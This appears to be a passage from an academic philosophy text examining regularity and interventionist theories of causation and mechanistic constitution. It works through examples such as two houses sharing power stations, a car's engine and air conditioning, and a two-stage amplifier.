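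Timing does not always distinguish a common cause from a causal chain. If causes must come before their effects and both houses light up at the same instant, Ann's power cannot be a cause of Ben's. But Baumgartner replies that Ann's line may be shorter than Ben's, so that electricity always reaches her first, as it would in a chain. Philosophers also disagree about whether causes must come before their effects. When one child goes down on a seesaw, the seesaw seems to go down at the same moment.

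### Redundancy in whole structures

Baumgartner and Falk, in *Boolean Difference-Making*, extend the ban on redundancy from single formulas to whole sets of them. Their example is a city with a wind farm and a nuclear plant. The city has power if the wind farm is operational and there is wind, or if the nuclear plant is operational. An alarm sounds if either of them is not operational. These two regularities imply another:

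The nuclear plant is operational if and only if either the city has power and the wind farm is not operational, or the alarm is silent.

No part of this formula is superfluous, so earlier regularity theories had to count the city's power as a cause of the plant's being operational. But the formula as a whole adds nothing to the two regularities about the city's power and the alarm. Baumgartner and Falk call such a formula structurally redundant and exclude it. About 35 per cent of the randomly drawn causal structures they simulated produced formulas of this kind.

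The two houses yield three formulas:

- C ∨ D ↔ A
- C ∨ D ∨ E ↔ B
- A ∨ E ↔ B

Given the formula for Ann's power, each formula for Ben's implies the other, so deleting either one removes the redundancy from the set. Deleting A ∨ E ↔ B leaves the common-cause structure, and deleting C ∨ D ∨ E ↔ B leaves the chain. A formula is structurally redundant only if it belongs to no minimal set. Each formula for Ben's power belongs to one, so neither is structurally redundant.

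Baumgartner and Falk discuss a table of this form and resort to adding factors. If the dependence between the two effects disappears when more factors are added, the structure is a common cause. If it never disappears, the structure is a chain, and both formulas are true of it, one describing direct causes and the other indirect ones. They also assume that every complete set of configurations corresponds to one determinate causal structure. Their new requirement thus removes many false causal relations that run from effects back to causes, but the case of the two houses remains as it was in 2007.

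De Souter (2025), in *A reductive INUS theory of causation*, agrees that this kind of ambiguity is harmless, since a model that skips the middle link of a chain is only a coarser description of the same chain. That is right if the structure is a chain. But if it is a common cause, the model with a middle link is false, because it represents Ann's power as a cause.

De Souter describes a different failure, in which two models conflict and adding factors does not decide between them. The following example simplifies De Souter's abstract one. A battery charges from a solar panel, or from the mains if the charger is on. A machine runs if it has both mains power and a charged battery. A second description is that the machine runs if there is mains power and the panel is working, or if the battery is charged and the panel is not working. If the battery is charged and the panel is not working, the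 charge must have come from the mains, just as hooters without a test must mean it is five o'clock. This second description is therefore true, and it makes the panel's not working a cause of the machine's running.

De Souter excludes this formula by adopting Zhang and Zhang's condition that no smaller selection of the factors in a minimal theory may determine the outcome. Mains power and the state of the battery determine whether the machine runs, so the formula with the panel fails the condition. But both formulas for Ben's power meet it. If we drop any factor from C, D and E, the rest no longer determine whether Ben has power, and the same is true of A and E.

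De Souter bases the case for the condition on structures complex enough that a theory's failure cannot be blamed on their simplicity. In these structures, each effect has at least one alternative cause that acts on nothing else in the model. De Souter has no proof that the condition identifies all such structures correctly, though simulations have produced no counterexample. Ann's power has no cause that acts on it alone, so even a proof would not cover her house.

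### Inference in the causal direction

Andreas and Günther (2024), in *A Lewisian regularity theory*, take another approach. They represent a case by a set of laws and a set of facts. Each law has an effect on the left and its causes on the right. For the two houses, the laws are:

A = C ∨ D

B = C ∨ D ∨ E

A = C ∨ D is true in the same rows of the table as C ∨ D ↔ A. The law's direction matters only when one "sets" a fact, that is, takes it as given and deletes the law that has it on the left. Setting Ann's power deletes A = C ∨ D, so one can no longer infer anything about the power stations from her lights.

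One event is a cause of another if both occur and one can select some of the laws and some of the actual facts so that these conditions hold:

1. After one sets the selected facts and the candidate cause, the effect follows from the laws that are left.
2. Without the candidate cause, the selected laws and facts do not entail the effect, but they would if one added any further fact.
3. The selected laws include the law for every factor downstream of the candidate cause, so that the paths leading from it stay intact.
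4. The candidate cause departs from what is normal, and so does every unselected fact that is neither upstream nor downstream of it.

The normality condition deals with other puzzles, such as a bodyguard who puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. An event ordinarily counts as less normal than its absence, so the condition doesn't change the result in the example of the houses.

On an evening when the first station is running and the second station and Ben's generator are off, Ann's power is not a cause of Ben's. To test whether it is, we set her power and delete the law that determines it. No remaining law mentions her power, so it contributes nothing to deriving Ben's. The selected laws and facts would have to entail his power without hers, which condition 2 forbids.

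The first station passes the test, because we can select both laws and the facts that the second station and the generator are off. These do not entail that Ben has power, but they do once we add that the first station is running.

If Ben's supply runs through Ann's fuse box, the law for his power is B = A ∨ E instead. This law still holds when one sets Ann's power, and Ben's power follows from it, so her power is now a cause of his. The definition gives the right result for both ways of wiring the houses. It works even when a single cause has two effects and there are no other factors, the case in which Baumgartner concedes that a spurious regularity would be permanent.

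The success depends on the choice of laws, however. Given the law for Ann's power, B = C ∨ D ∨ E and B = A ∨ E are true in exactly the same rows. The definition gives different answers only because somebody has already decided which of them is the law, which requires knowing how the electrician wired the houses. Andreas and Günther acknowledge that they take the direction of the laws as given and that their theory is therefore not reductive. It explains which particular events cause which, given the general causal laws, but a regularity theory was supposed to derive those laws from the regularities.

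Andreas and Günther's earlier theory, in *A Regularity Theory of Causation*, did aim to be reductive. It takes the laws from the table by keeping only "direct" regularities. Roughly, a regularity is indirect if it runs through an intermediate factor that has a minimal theory of its own. For the two houses, this rule picks the wrong law. C ∨ D ∨ E ↔ B counts as indirect, because one can go from the stations to Ann's power and from there to Ben's. A ∨ E ↔ B counts as direct, so the theory makes Ann's power a cause of Ben's. The theory also requires regularities to remain non-redundant when further factors are added, but it too gives the right result only once those factors include Ann's generator or her fuse.

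Andreas and Günther gave up the reductive aim, at least for now, because of a dilemma they found in Baumgartner's theory and their own. Judging what caused what on a particular occasion requires assuming that the description of the case is complete, since a missing factor can change the answer. But finding the direction of causation may require adding factors, which is impossible if the description is already complete. The same difficulty arises with the houses, because if the five factors are all there are, no generator or fuse can be added for Ann, and her power remains a cause of Ben's.

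Andreas and Günther are optimistic that a reductive theory is still possible. They suggest treating a small model as an abstraction from a larger one in which every effect has several causes, but they leave the details for another paper. For Ann's house, the larger model would have to contain, as well as several causes, something that affects her power but not Ben's.

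## The ashtray and the air conditioning of a moving car

Nobody would mistake the hooters or Ann's lights for working parts of the things they accompany, because the hooters are in another city and the lights are in another house. A car's air conditioning, however, is inside the car. Baumgartner and Casini use the example of a cruising car to explain Craver's theory and their own, which defines constituents by the causes they share with the phenomenon. They do not apply Couch's and Harbecke's definitions to this example, so the tables and formulas below are not theirs.

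Five factors are enough for most of the case:

- R: the engine is running.
- T: the drive is engaged, so that the engine can turn the wheels.
- S: the air-conditioning switch is on.
- K: the air conditioning is running.
- P: the car is cruising.

Suppose the car cruises exactly when the engine is running and the drive is engaged, and the air conditioning runs exactly when the engine is running and its switch is on. This ignores hills, tow ropes and brakes.

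### What the parthood clause excludes

Harbecke's third clause requires the constituents' activities to be part of the phenomenon. This excludes the Manchester hooters and the thermometer on the laboratory wall.

The requirement that constituents be parts also excludes many things the car needs. In their 2025 article, Baumgartner and Casini discuss a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle between the pedals. Riding depends on the bracket, but also on gravity and a moderate temperature. If only parts of the bicycle can be constituents, then of these only the bracket is a candidate. Harbecke's clause is stricter because it applies to the whole minimally sufficient condition, so the grip of the road cannot even be one of the unnamed factors in X and has to belong to the constant background.

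The clause excludes very little inside the car. As Baumgartner and Casini point out, most writers on mechanisms use a "thin" notion of parthood, on which one thing is part of another if it lies within the region that the other occupies. The air conditioning's compressor, the ashtray, a wasp on the rear window and a passenger's singing all pass this test. Harbecke adopts a richer theory of parts and wholes, which adds rules about when parts make up a whole and when two wholes are the same. These rules don't exclude the irrelevant items either, because they are not about what the parts do.

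The third clause is also the only one that distinguishes constituents from causes, since the first two could equally well define a cause. Baumgartner and Casini suspect that Harbecke's theory follows the analysis of causation too closely to define a relation that is distinctly non-causal.

### The ashtray

A stands for the presence of an ashtray. R ∧ T ∧ A is sufficient for the cruise, but R ∧ T is sufficient without A, so the ashtray is redundant. It is redundant even if every car has an ashtray. In that case, any condition that is sufficient together with A is also sufficient by itself, because it never occurs without A. The ashtray also cannot replace the engine in a sufficient condition, since a car with an ashtray, an engaged drive and a stopped engine does not cruise.

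The same reasoning excludes the idle part D from Couch's structure ABCD and waste products from the mechanism of colour discrimination. Every eye may contain some waste, but the receptors and other working parts are sufficient for colour discrimination without it.

However, this reasoning also removes an axle that never breaks. If every car in the table has a sound axle, the axle is as redundant as the ashtray. The table can distinguish the two only if it also includes cars without ashtrays, which cruise, and cars with broken axles, which do not. According to Baumgartner and Casini, Craver and two colleagues count the bicycle's bracket as a constituent of biking. Harbecke's definition can count it as one only if brackets sometimes fail. A constant part may therefore be missing from a minimally sufficient condition without this being evidence that the part is idle.

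Couch's version faces a further difficulty because it concerns a single occasion, on which A, B, C, D and the capacity are all present. In a table with only this row, each of the four factors is sufficient by itself. Couch identifies the irrelevant parts as those "whose absence does not affect the presence of the capacity", which requires a comparison with another case. If that case is real, the definition depends on what happens on many occasions, as Harbecke's does. If it is imaginary, the definition depends on what would have happened otherwise, which regularities alone do not determine.

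An ashtray can also stop being inert. If a driver smokes only when cruising, ash falling into the tray guarantees that the car is cruising. The falling ash is then minimally sufficient by itself, so the requirement of minimal sufficiency no longer excludes it. The requirement doesn't exclude the air conditioning either.

### The air conditioning with a switch

The table lists all the combinations of engine, drive and switch.

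| Row | R: engine | T: drive | S: switch | K: air conditioning | K ∧ T | P: cruise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

K ∧ T is present only in row 1, where the car cruises, so it is sufficient for the cruise. K is not sufficient alone, because in row 3 the car stands still with the engine idling and the air conditioning on. T is not sufficient alone either, as rows 5 and 6 show. K ∧ T is therefore minimally sufficient, and the air conditioning passes the bare INUS test that Couch borrows from Mackie. (The switch does not pass, because in row 5 the switch is on and the drive is engaged but the car stands still.)

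Whether the air conditioning is redundant depends on which factor one removes first. The set of all three factors R, K and T is sufficient for the cruise, and it remains sufficient if one removes either K or R, but not both. Couch could answer that the car would keep going without the air conditioning but not without the engine. That is true, and row 2 is an example, but Couch's definition does not require considering row 2.

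Harbecke's second clause does. The following formula is true in every row:

(R ∧ T) ∨ (K ∧ T) ↔ P

If we remove K ∧ T, the formula stays true, because R ∧ T covers both rows in which the car cruises. If we remove R ∧ T instead, nothing covers row 2. The only minimal theory of the cruise is therefore R ∧ T ↔ P, which does not include the air conditioning.

This exclusion is easier to come by than that of the hooters, which required somebody to run a test at exactly five o'clock. Here it only takes somebody driving with the air conditioning off. A second way of powering the car makes it less secure, though. Take a hybrid car in which the petrol engine still drives the air conditioning, and let M mean that the electric motor is running. The car now cruises if the drive is engaged and either R or M is present. Suppose the driver only ever switches off the air conditioning on trips during which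 the electric motor is running. Then this formula is true and contains nothing redundant:

(K ∧ T) ∨ (M ∧ T) ↔ P

The air conditioning is again part of a minimal theory. A trip on the petrol engine alone with the air conditioning off would exclude it.

### The air conditioning without a switch

If the manufacturer leaves out the switch, K and R become coextensive, and only four configurations of the ordinary car remain.

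| R: engine | K: air conditioning | T: drive | P: cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cruise has two minimal theories, R ∧ T ↔ P and K ∧ T ↔ P. Both are true in every row, and neither contains anything redundant. The air conditioning satisfies Harbecke's first two clauses and Couch's definition.

Requiring a constituent to belong to every minimal theory of the phenomenon would exclude the engine as well as the air conditioning, since the second theory omits the engine. A mechanism without idle parts also has several minimal theories, so the existence of two is not a sign that something is wrong. Harbecke (2018), in *Two challenges for a boolean approach to constitutive inference*, divides a mechanism into "slices", sets of factors none of which causes another. Different slices belong to different minimally sufficient conditions.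 In the car, the running engine and the engaged drive form one slice, and the turning wheels, which they cause, form another. If the road always grips, the turning of the wheels is by itself sufficient and necessary for the cruise, so it gives a third minimal theory. The engine and wheels are both constituents, although no minimal theory contains them both. A definition that admits both must accept membership in one minimal theory as enough, so it also admits the air conditioning.

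Some real side effects have no switch. The needle of a working speedometer, for example, moves whenever the wheels turn, and the driver cannot turn it off. The needle is excluded because cars sometimes drive with broken speedometers.

Computing the minimal theories more thoroughly does not help. In *Uncovering Constitutive-Mechanistic Models in the Cognitive and Biological Sciences*, Mierau, Harbecke and Schmidt present a program that takes a truth table and returns the mechanistic models that fit it. They found that the factors' levels cannot be inferred from the table alone, so the user must specify them first. They also gave CNA, an existing program for finding causal structures, data on two levels of an invented mechanism. Even though they told CNA which factors were at the lower level, none of the 160 solutions it returned was a proper mechanistic model. Their own program returns proper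 models, but often more than one, and they hold that choosing between them is partly pragmatic.

The car's engine and air conditioning are on the same level, so specifying levels does not distinguish them. The choice between them also does not seem pragmatic, because only the engine moves the car, whichever description a mechanic finds convenient.

Harbecke and Couch both have further requirements that might exclude the air conditioning.

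### Covering the region of the phenomenon

Harbecke's third clause also requires the parts together to cover the whole region of the phenomenon. Whether the air conditioning meets this requirement depends on where the cruise takes place. It may seem to fail because the compressor and the drive do not take up the space where the engine is.

If the cruise takes place in the whole car, the engine doesn't qualify as a constituent either, because the engine and the drive do not fill the boot or the back seat. Harbecke remarks that if a rat's learning took place partly outside the rat, something outside the rat would have to be relevant to it. By the same reasoning, something in the boot would have to be relevant to the cruise. Adding things like the luggage and the spare wheel could make the condition fill the car, but they are redundant, so the condition would no longer be minimally sufficient.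 No condition could be both minimal and large enough, so the cruise would have no constituents.

Suppose instead that the cruise takes place only where the engine, the drive and the wheels are. The clause then excludes the compressor because it is outside the region. But anyone who draws this boundary has already decided that the engine belongs to the mechanism and the compressor does not. Somebody who believed that the air conditioning moved the car would draw the boundary around the compressor. The narrow region also creates a problem for the engine. A condition that includes only the engine and the drive does not cover the wheels, but adding the wheels' turning to it would be redundant.

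Harbecke's own way of describing types avoids these difficulties. It treats an active receptor as a region of space and time with the property of "hosting an active NMDA-receptor". A whole car can likewise host a running engine, and then the engine's running covers the car without any luggage. But the whole car also hosts a running air conditioner and anything else inside it, so on this reading the coverage requirement excludes nothing that the first half of the clause lets in.

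### Treating the two as one type

Another reply starts from Harbecke's view, which follows the philosopher D. H. Mellor, that two types are identical if it is a law that they have the same instances. David Lewis required them to have the same instances in every possible world. Harbecke objects that scientists can study only our world and its laws, so on Lewis's view they could never discover that water is H2O.

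The engine's running and the air conditioning's running are clearly distinct types. An engine burns fuel and turns a shaft, while an air conditioner cools the cabin, and a mechanic can take one out of the car and leave the other in. If they were one type, there would be no separate side effect for the definition to admit by mistake.

Harbecke's theory comes close to this result, even if nobody offers it as a reply. When a minimal theory has a single disjunct, Harbecke identifies that disjunct with the phenomenon. The car without a switch has one such theory with R ∧ T and another with K ∧ T. If each is identical to the cruise, they are identical to each other, so running the engine with the drive engaged is the same as running the air conditioning with the drive engaged. Nobody wants an identity between two neighbouring devices in a car, although identifying a phenomenon with its mechanism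 is a respectable position, and Molina Marchese (2026) argues that mechanists are committed to such identities between mind and brain.

The word "law" lets Harbecke avoid this counterexample. In Mellor's example, every sample of water is H2O, and anything else would also be H2O if it were water. The engine and the air conditioning lack this connection, since the engine could run without the air conditioning if the belt between them snapped. They run together because of how the manufacturer built the car, so Harbecke need not identify them.

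This avoids the absurd identity, but it leaves the air conditioning among the constituents. The clauses on sufficiency and necessity require only that the regularities hold, and they do hold as long as no belt snaps. One could require these regularities to be lawful as well. The laws of nature allow a car with a snapped belt to cruise, so K ∧ T would no longer be necessary, and the air conditioning would be excluded from the constituents.

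Of all the repairs to the regularity definitions considered here, this seems to me... the most promising, because it is not circular.

Which configurations the laws allow and which parts are constituents are separate questions. Requiring regularities to be lawful also takes away some of the theory's appeal. Harbecke finds the theory beautiful because it defines constitution almost entirely by which types have which instances, but a lawful regularity also covers cases that never occur. To find out what would happen if the belt snapped, researchers have to cut one or work it out from what the engine and the compressor do.

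The repair also fits badly with Harbecke's view that types are sets of regions. Two sets with the same members are the same set, whether or not any law is involved. If each region is a whole car at a time, and no belt ever snaps, "hosting a running engine" and "hosting a running air conditioner" have the same members, so they are the same type. Smaller regions would separate them, since the space around the cylinders contains no compressor, but that space doesn't contain a cruising car either, so we would lose the regularity between the engine and the cruise.

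### A stronger kind of necessity

Couch's theory can respond to this example differently. It holds that a mechanism metaphysically ensures its capacity, which is stronger than the way a cause ensures its effect. The air conditioning and the drive do not ensure the cruise in this sense, because somebody could power the compressor from a wall socket while the car stood in a garage.

But a running engine and an engaged drive do not guarantee that the car moves either. If the car is on a jack, the wheels spin in the air. A condition that strictly guarantees motion must also require that the wheels roll along the road without slipping. A wheel that rolls this way carries its hub forward by one circumference per turn, whatever is turning it. The engine is then redundant, so the stronger requirement excludes it along with the air conditioning.

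One can count the engine as a constituent by defining cruising as moving under the engine's power. The engine is then necessary for cruising and the air conditioning is not, as it should be. But this result comes from the description of the phenomenon, which already states that the engine moves the car.

Couch does not specify what the necessity consists in and requires only that some suitable account exist. If the necessity rests on laws of nature, the reply amounts to requiring lawful regularities. If it rests on what each part contributes to the capacity, the reply presupposes the distinction between constituents and mere parts. If it concerns all possible worlds, Harbecke's objection to Lewis applies, since scientists cannot observe other worlds.

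Couch also notes that on this theory a mechanistic explanation logically entails what it explains. But entailment does not distinguish the engine from the air conditioning. Given how the manufacturer connected the parts, one can deduce that the car is cruising from the fact that the air conditioning is running and the drive is engaged, but this deduction does not explain why the car moves.

### Testing for dead ends

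Harbecke has also dealt with sterile effects directly, under the name "dead ends", in a method for finding constituents. The method tests factors together only if none of them causes another. For the car, researchers would test the engine with the drive, and the air conditioning with the drive, but never the engine with the air conditioning. In each test they vary the factors, keep everything else that matters to the phenomenon the same, and see whether the phenomenon changes.

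In the car with a switch, turning off the air conditioning while the engine runs does not affect the cruise, so the method does not count the air conditioning as a constituent. Harbecke also considers a causal chain that runs in the same place as the phenomenon without affecting it, as the mechanism of a dashboard clock might. The tests exclude such a chain in the same way.

In the car without a switch, researchers have to stop the air conditioning without stopping the engine, for instance by cutting the belt. Harbecke assumes that they can act on a factor directly, without changing its causes. If they stop the engine instead, the air conditioning and the car both stop. Harbecke would not accept this as a test of the air conditioning, because another constituent has changed too.

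That is the right answer, but stopping the engine is a good test of the engine, even though it also stops the air conditioning. We can treat the two differently only if we know that the engine drives the air conditioning and not the other way round. Harbecke says that researchers need no prior causal knowledge when they test a single factor. But they still need to know that whatever stopped the air conditioning did not also stop something else that the cruise depends on.

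Harbecke concedes that the method still lacks a theory of causation and suggests that a regularity theory could supply one. But in the car without a switch, the engine and the air conditioning always run together, so regularities between them cannot show which one drives the other. If nobody ever cuts a belt and none ever breaks, Harbecke's method cannot determine whether the air conditioning is a constituent, while the definition counts it as one.

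## The same car when constituents are defined by shared causes

Baumgartner and Casini's abductive theory defines the constituents of a phenomenon by the causes they share with it, instead of trying to derive constitution from regularities. It takes the causal relations in and around the system as given. This should help with the car whose air conditioning has no switch, because we can now use the fact that the engine drives the air conditioning and not the other way round.

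### Why nobody can change the phenomenon alone

The theory grew out of the objection that Craver's ideal interventions do not exist. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, illustrate this with the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Certain cells release potassium ions, lose pressure and collapse, and these events are constituents of the leaf's movement. The movement cannot change unless something inside the leaf changes, so a touch that changes the movement also changes at least one constituent. The movement does not cause that change, because the two happen in the same place at the same time, and most writers on mechanisms assume that causes are separate from their effects. The touch must therefore act on the movement and on the cells along two paths. Philosophers call such an intervention "fat-handed".

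However, one can sometimes change a constituent without changing the phenomenon. For example, the cells might release their ions in a slightly different pattern and the leaf might still fold exactly as before.

Not everyone accepts that there are two paths. In his blog post *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, Gualtiero Piccinini compares the situation to pushing a cart full of groceries, where one push moves the groceries because they are part of the loaded cart. Baumgartner replied in the comments that the argument's conclusion follows from five assumptions. These include that a phenomenon is not identical with its constituents and that a causal path is an ordered list of variables, so two lists with different members are different paths. Piccinini answered that the path in question is partly causal and partly constitutive.

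The dispute matters less than it seems because, as Beate Krickel pointed out in the same discussion, Baumgartner and Casini need only that a single intervention changes both things at once without either causing the other, and Piccinini's cart meets that condition too. Someone who identifies the phenomenon with its constituents taken together can reject the argument, but Baumgartner and Casini exclude that view from the start.

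If every touch changes both the leaf and its cells, the touch is enough to explain why they change together, just as the power stations explain why Ann and Ben have power at the same time. No single experiment can therefore prove that a part is a constituent. But once Ann buys a generator, she can have power when Ben doesn't, whereas researchers can never separate a phenomenon from its constituents in this way, whatever further causes they introduce. Constitution explains why, and a model with only common causes doesn't. Baumgartner and Casini therefore infer constitution as the best explanation, which is why they call the theory abductive.

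### The three conditions

On this theory, a part is a constituent of a phenomenon if and only if it belongs to at least one set of parts that meets three conditions:

1. **Parthood.** Whatever the members of the set do on a given occasion is part of an occurrence of the phenomenon.
2. **Coupling.** Every cause of the phenomenon, among the variables under study, also changes at least one member of the set. If any member is removed, this is no longer true.
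3. **No de-coupling.** The coupling survives every enlargement of the set of variables.

Parthood is again meant in the thin sense, so everything in the car counts as a part. To show how the other conditions work, the table lists four things that can start or stop the cruise and the parts whose behaviour each of them changes. The air conditioning is switched on throughout, and the tow truck pulls the car with the engine off and the drive disengaged.

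| Cause of a change in the cruise | Engine | Drive | Wheels | Air conditioning | Ashtray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the key | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Moving the gear lever | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| A crash | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A tow truck | no | no | yes | no | no |

The set of all five parts is coupled with the cruise, since each row has at least one "yes", but two of the parts are redundant. Baumgartner and Casini observe that a crash can warp the ashtray and stop the car, but that it also damages the engine, so the set covers crashes without the ashtray. The air conditioning is redundant too, because whatever changes both it and the cruise also changes the engine. They conclude that the engine, the transmission of momentum to the axle and the turning wheels form a set without redundant members, and that these three are the constituents.

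### Dropping the engine

That conclusion does not follow from the conditions. The wheels have a "yes" in every row, so the set that contains only the wheels is coupled with the cruise. The engine is then as redundant as the ashtray. It would belong in the set with the wheels only if some cause of the cruise changed the engine but not the wheels. No cause does, because the engine moves the car only by turning the wheels. The same is true of any mechanism in which one constituent works through another.

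The theory can still count the engine as a constituent, since a part needs to belong to only one suitable set. If the tow truck is left out for now, the engine and the drive together cover the key, the gear lever and the crash. Neither is redundant, since the key changes only the engine and the gear lever changes only the drive. The engine therefore belongs to one set and the wheels to another, much as Harbecke assigns them to different slices. Baumgartner and Casini allow for this in their 2025 article, where they write that both kidneys are constituents of the regulation of the blood's concentration because each belongs to some minimal set, "possibly not both in the same set".

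But the tow truck breaks the coupling between the cruise and the set of engine and drive, because it moves the car without changing the engine or the drive. The third condition requires the coupling to survive every enlargement, so this set fails. One could add the towing eye, the ring for the tow rope. The set then covers the tow truck, but the towing eye becomes a constituent of the cruise, and the next enlargement might include a steep hill or somebody pushing the car from behind. Adding the wheels would cover all of these and make the engine redundant again.

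The alternative is to define cruising as moving under the engine's power, so that a tow truck cannot cause it. The engine can then belong even to a set that includes the wheels, because when the fuel runs out on a downhill road, the engine stops and the cruise ends while the wheels keep turning. Baumgartner and Casini's own set is plausible on this definition. But as with Couch's appeal to a stronger necessity, the description of the phenomenon already states that the engine moves the car.

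The theory also has an odd result for the bicycle's bottom bracket. The 2025 article excludes the bracket from the constituents of the bicycle's movement because it is a standing condition and shares no causes with the movement. Yet the article also lists rust and dust among the things that can affect the bracket, and says that the bracket influences the movement. Rust that seizes the bracket stops the bicycle, so the bracket and the movement do share a cause. The theory can safely exclude the bracket only if nothing ever happens to it, and an axle to which nothing ever happened would then be excluded too.

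### The air conditioning again

In the car with a switch, one might try replacing the engine with the air conditioning in the set that also contains the drive. But turning the key with the switch off starts the cruise without changing either the air conditioning or the drive, so the new set is not coupled.

This depends on how one reads "every cause". Baumgartner and Casini use James Woodward's theory of causation, on which the key counts as a cause of the air conditioning if turning the key makes a difference to it while other relevant factors stay fixed at some value. Turning the key does make a difference when the switch is fixed at "on", so the key is a common cause of the cruise and the air conditioning even on days when the switch is off, and the set of air conditioning and drive passes the test. The set is excluded only if the coupling has to hold on each occasion. Baumgartner and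 Casini seem to intend this, since they also say that any change in the phenomenon goes with a change in some member of the set.

Without a switch, the air conditioning can replace the engine on either reading. Whatever starts or stops the engine also starts or stops the air conditioning, and the gear lever changes the drive. Baumgartner and Casini informally exclude the air conditioning because the causes it shares with the cruise always reach it through the engine. That is true, but none of the three conditions concerns the route by which a cause reaches a part. Adding a condition that does would not help, since the key also reaches the wheels through the engine.

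The answer therefore depends on whether some enlargement of the set of variables breaks the tie. Cutting the belt does not break the tie directly, because it stops the air conditioning without affecting the cruise, and coupling concerns only causes of the cruise. But once the variables include the state of the belt, somebody can turn the key with the belt cut. The car then sets off, while neither the air conditioning nor the drive changes.

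This counts as long as someone could cut a belt, even if nobody does, because the theory defines constitution by the impossibility of separating the phenomenon from the set. On this point the theory does better than the regularity definitions and achieves roughly what requiring lawful regularities would.

A tow truck can also move the car. If we count every possible cause of the car's motion, the set of engine and drive therefore fails along with the set of air conditioning and drive. If we count only the causes that actually operate, and nobody tows cars or cuts belts, both sets pass. The theory distinguishes the engine from the air conditioning only when the phenomenon is motion under the engine's power, which rules out the tow truck but not the cut belt.

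Refuting the coupling of one set does not quite rule out the air conditioning as a constituent either. Suppose the car has a warning lamp that lights whenever the engine runs without the air conditioning. The air conditioning, the lamp and the drive then form a coupled set with no redundant members, at least until someone starts the car with the belt cut and the bulb blown. Baumgartner and Casini acknowledge that a single cause can refute the coupling of a particular set, but that researchers can conclude a part is not a constituent only after repeatedly searching for a suitable set that contains it and failing to find one.

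The 2025 article nonetheless presents the theory, restated with minimality as a separate fourth condition, as the one that does what Craver originally wanted. Because its conditions are both necessary and sufficient, it can be used to identify mere parts as well as constituents. It also keeps constitution distinct from causation. Theories of causation require a certain kind of intervention, difference or process to exist for something to be a cause, whereas this theory requires that no separating intervention exists for a constituent. Both claims seem right, but a criterion that distinguishes constituents from mere parts can still misclassify some parts.

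### One behaviour at a time

Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel (2020), in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, offer a simpler test, which they present as a sufficient condition. They accept that interventions on a mechanism change several levels at once, but want them to be precise within each level. According to the definition quoted in Kistler's *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms* (2025), an intervention is "horizontally surgical" with respect to a part if it causes the part's behaviour, any changes it causes in the part and the phenomenon are simultaneous, and it directly causes at most one behaviour on each lower level. A part of the phenomenon is a constituent if some possible intervention of this kind changes both the part and the phenomenon.

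Kistler objects that real mechanisms rarely allow such interventions. Kistler's example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when something touches its head. The touch acts directly on the first nerve cells in a chain and reaches the later ones only through them, so Kistler concludes that the test can identify at most the first link. This assumes that an intervention on a process must change its initial stage. The assumption fits a reflex set off by touch, but it doesn't fit a cruising car, because a driver can brake mid-cruise and the brakes act directly on the wheels.

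Kistler's point about parallel activities is harder to answer. A touch sets off several kinds of sensory cell at once, and within each cell many channel molecules change shape together, so the intervention directly causes more than one behaviour on these levels. The car's brakes raise the same problem because they slow four wheels. Treating the turning of the wheels as a single behaviour doesn't help, since the definition covers every lower level and the next one down still has four wheels.

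Kistler adds that the test does not match what experimenters do. They change one variable and measure another a little later to trace a causal influence, rather than looking for two simultaneous effects of one intervention. Kistler proposes that they build a separate causal model for each candidate part, then combine the models using what they know about where and when each activity takes place.

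The definition also doesn't clearly exclude the air conditioning. It requires only that the intervention cause the part's behaviour, directly or indirectly. Suppose somebody starts the car that has no switch while it is already in gear. Turning the key acts directly only on the engine, which then sets both the car and the air conditioning going. If they start at the same moment, the air conditioning meets the definition. A difference of a few milliseconds would exclude it, but that difference has little to do with whether the air conditioning moves the car.

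### Searching for constituents with an algorithm

Gebharter (2017), in *Uncovering constitutive relevance relations in mechanisms*, proposed removing irrelevant parts with the PC algorithm, which researchers normally use to find causes in statistical data. PC first links every variable to every other, then deletes the link between two variables if they are independent given certain other variables. Gebharter applies it to the phenomenon and its parts together, treating constitution as if it were a direct and deterministic form of causation. Researchers can then use their knowledge of what is part of what to identify which of the remaining links are constitutive.

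This looks promising for the car with a switch. Once we know that the engine is running, the fact that the air conditioning is on adds no information about whether the car is cruising, so PC deletes the link between the air conditioning and the cruise. But if the data also include the turning of the wheels, and this settles whether the car is cruising, the engine adds no information either, and PC deletes its link too. In the car without a switch, once we know whether either the engine or the air conditioning is on, the other adds no information about the cruise, so PC can delete both links.

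Casini and Baumgartner, in *Constitution and Causal Roles*, show how serious this problem is with a two-stage amplifier, in which one transistor strengthens a signal and passes it to another. Suppose the input is 2 volts, the first transistor doubles it and the second quadruples the result. The first adds 2 volts and the second 12, so the amplifier's total gain is 14 volts. Any two of these three gains determine the third. If we know the total and the second transistor's gain, for example, the input gives no further information about the first transistor's gain. PC therefore deletes the transistors' links to the input, which plainly affects them, and to the distortion in the loudspeaker.

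PC assumes faithfulness, which means that such independencies reflect the absence of a causal connection. Gebharter knew that deterministic relations threaten this assumption and restricted the method to systems with two levels, but the amplifier has only two levels, so the restriction does not exclude it. Even if the transistors' gains cannot be inferred from the total gain, they determine it, so once they are known, no other variable adds information about it. Gebharter accepts the consequence that phenomena have no causes or effects of their own. Casini and Baumgartner reply that biologists and social scientists routinely study what such phenomena cause.

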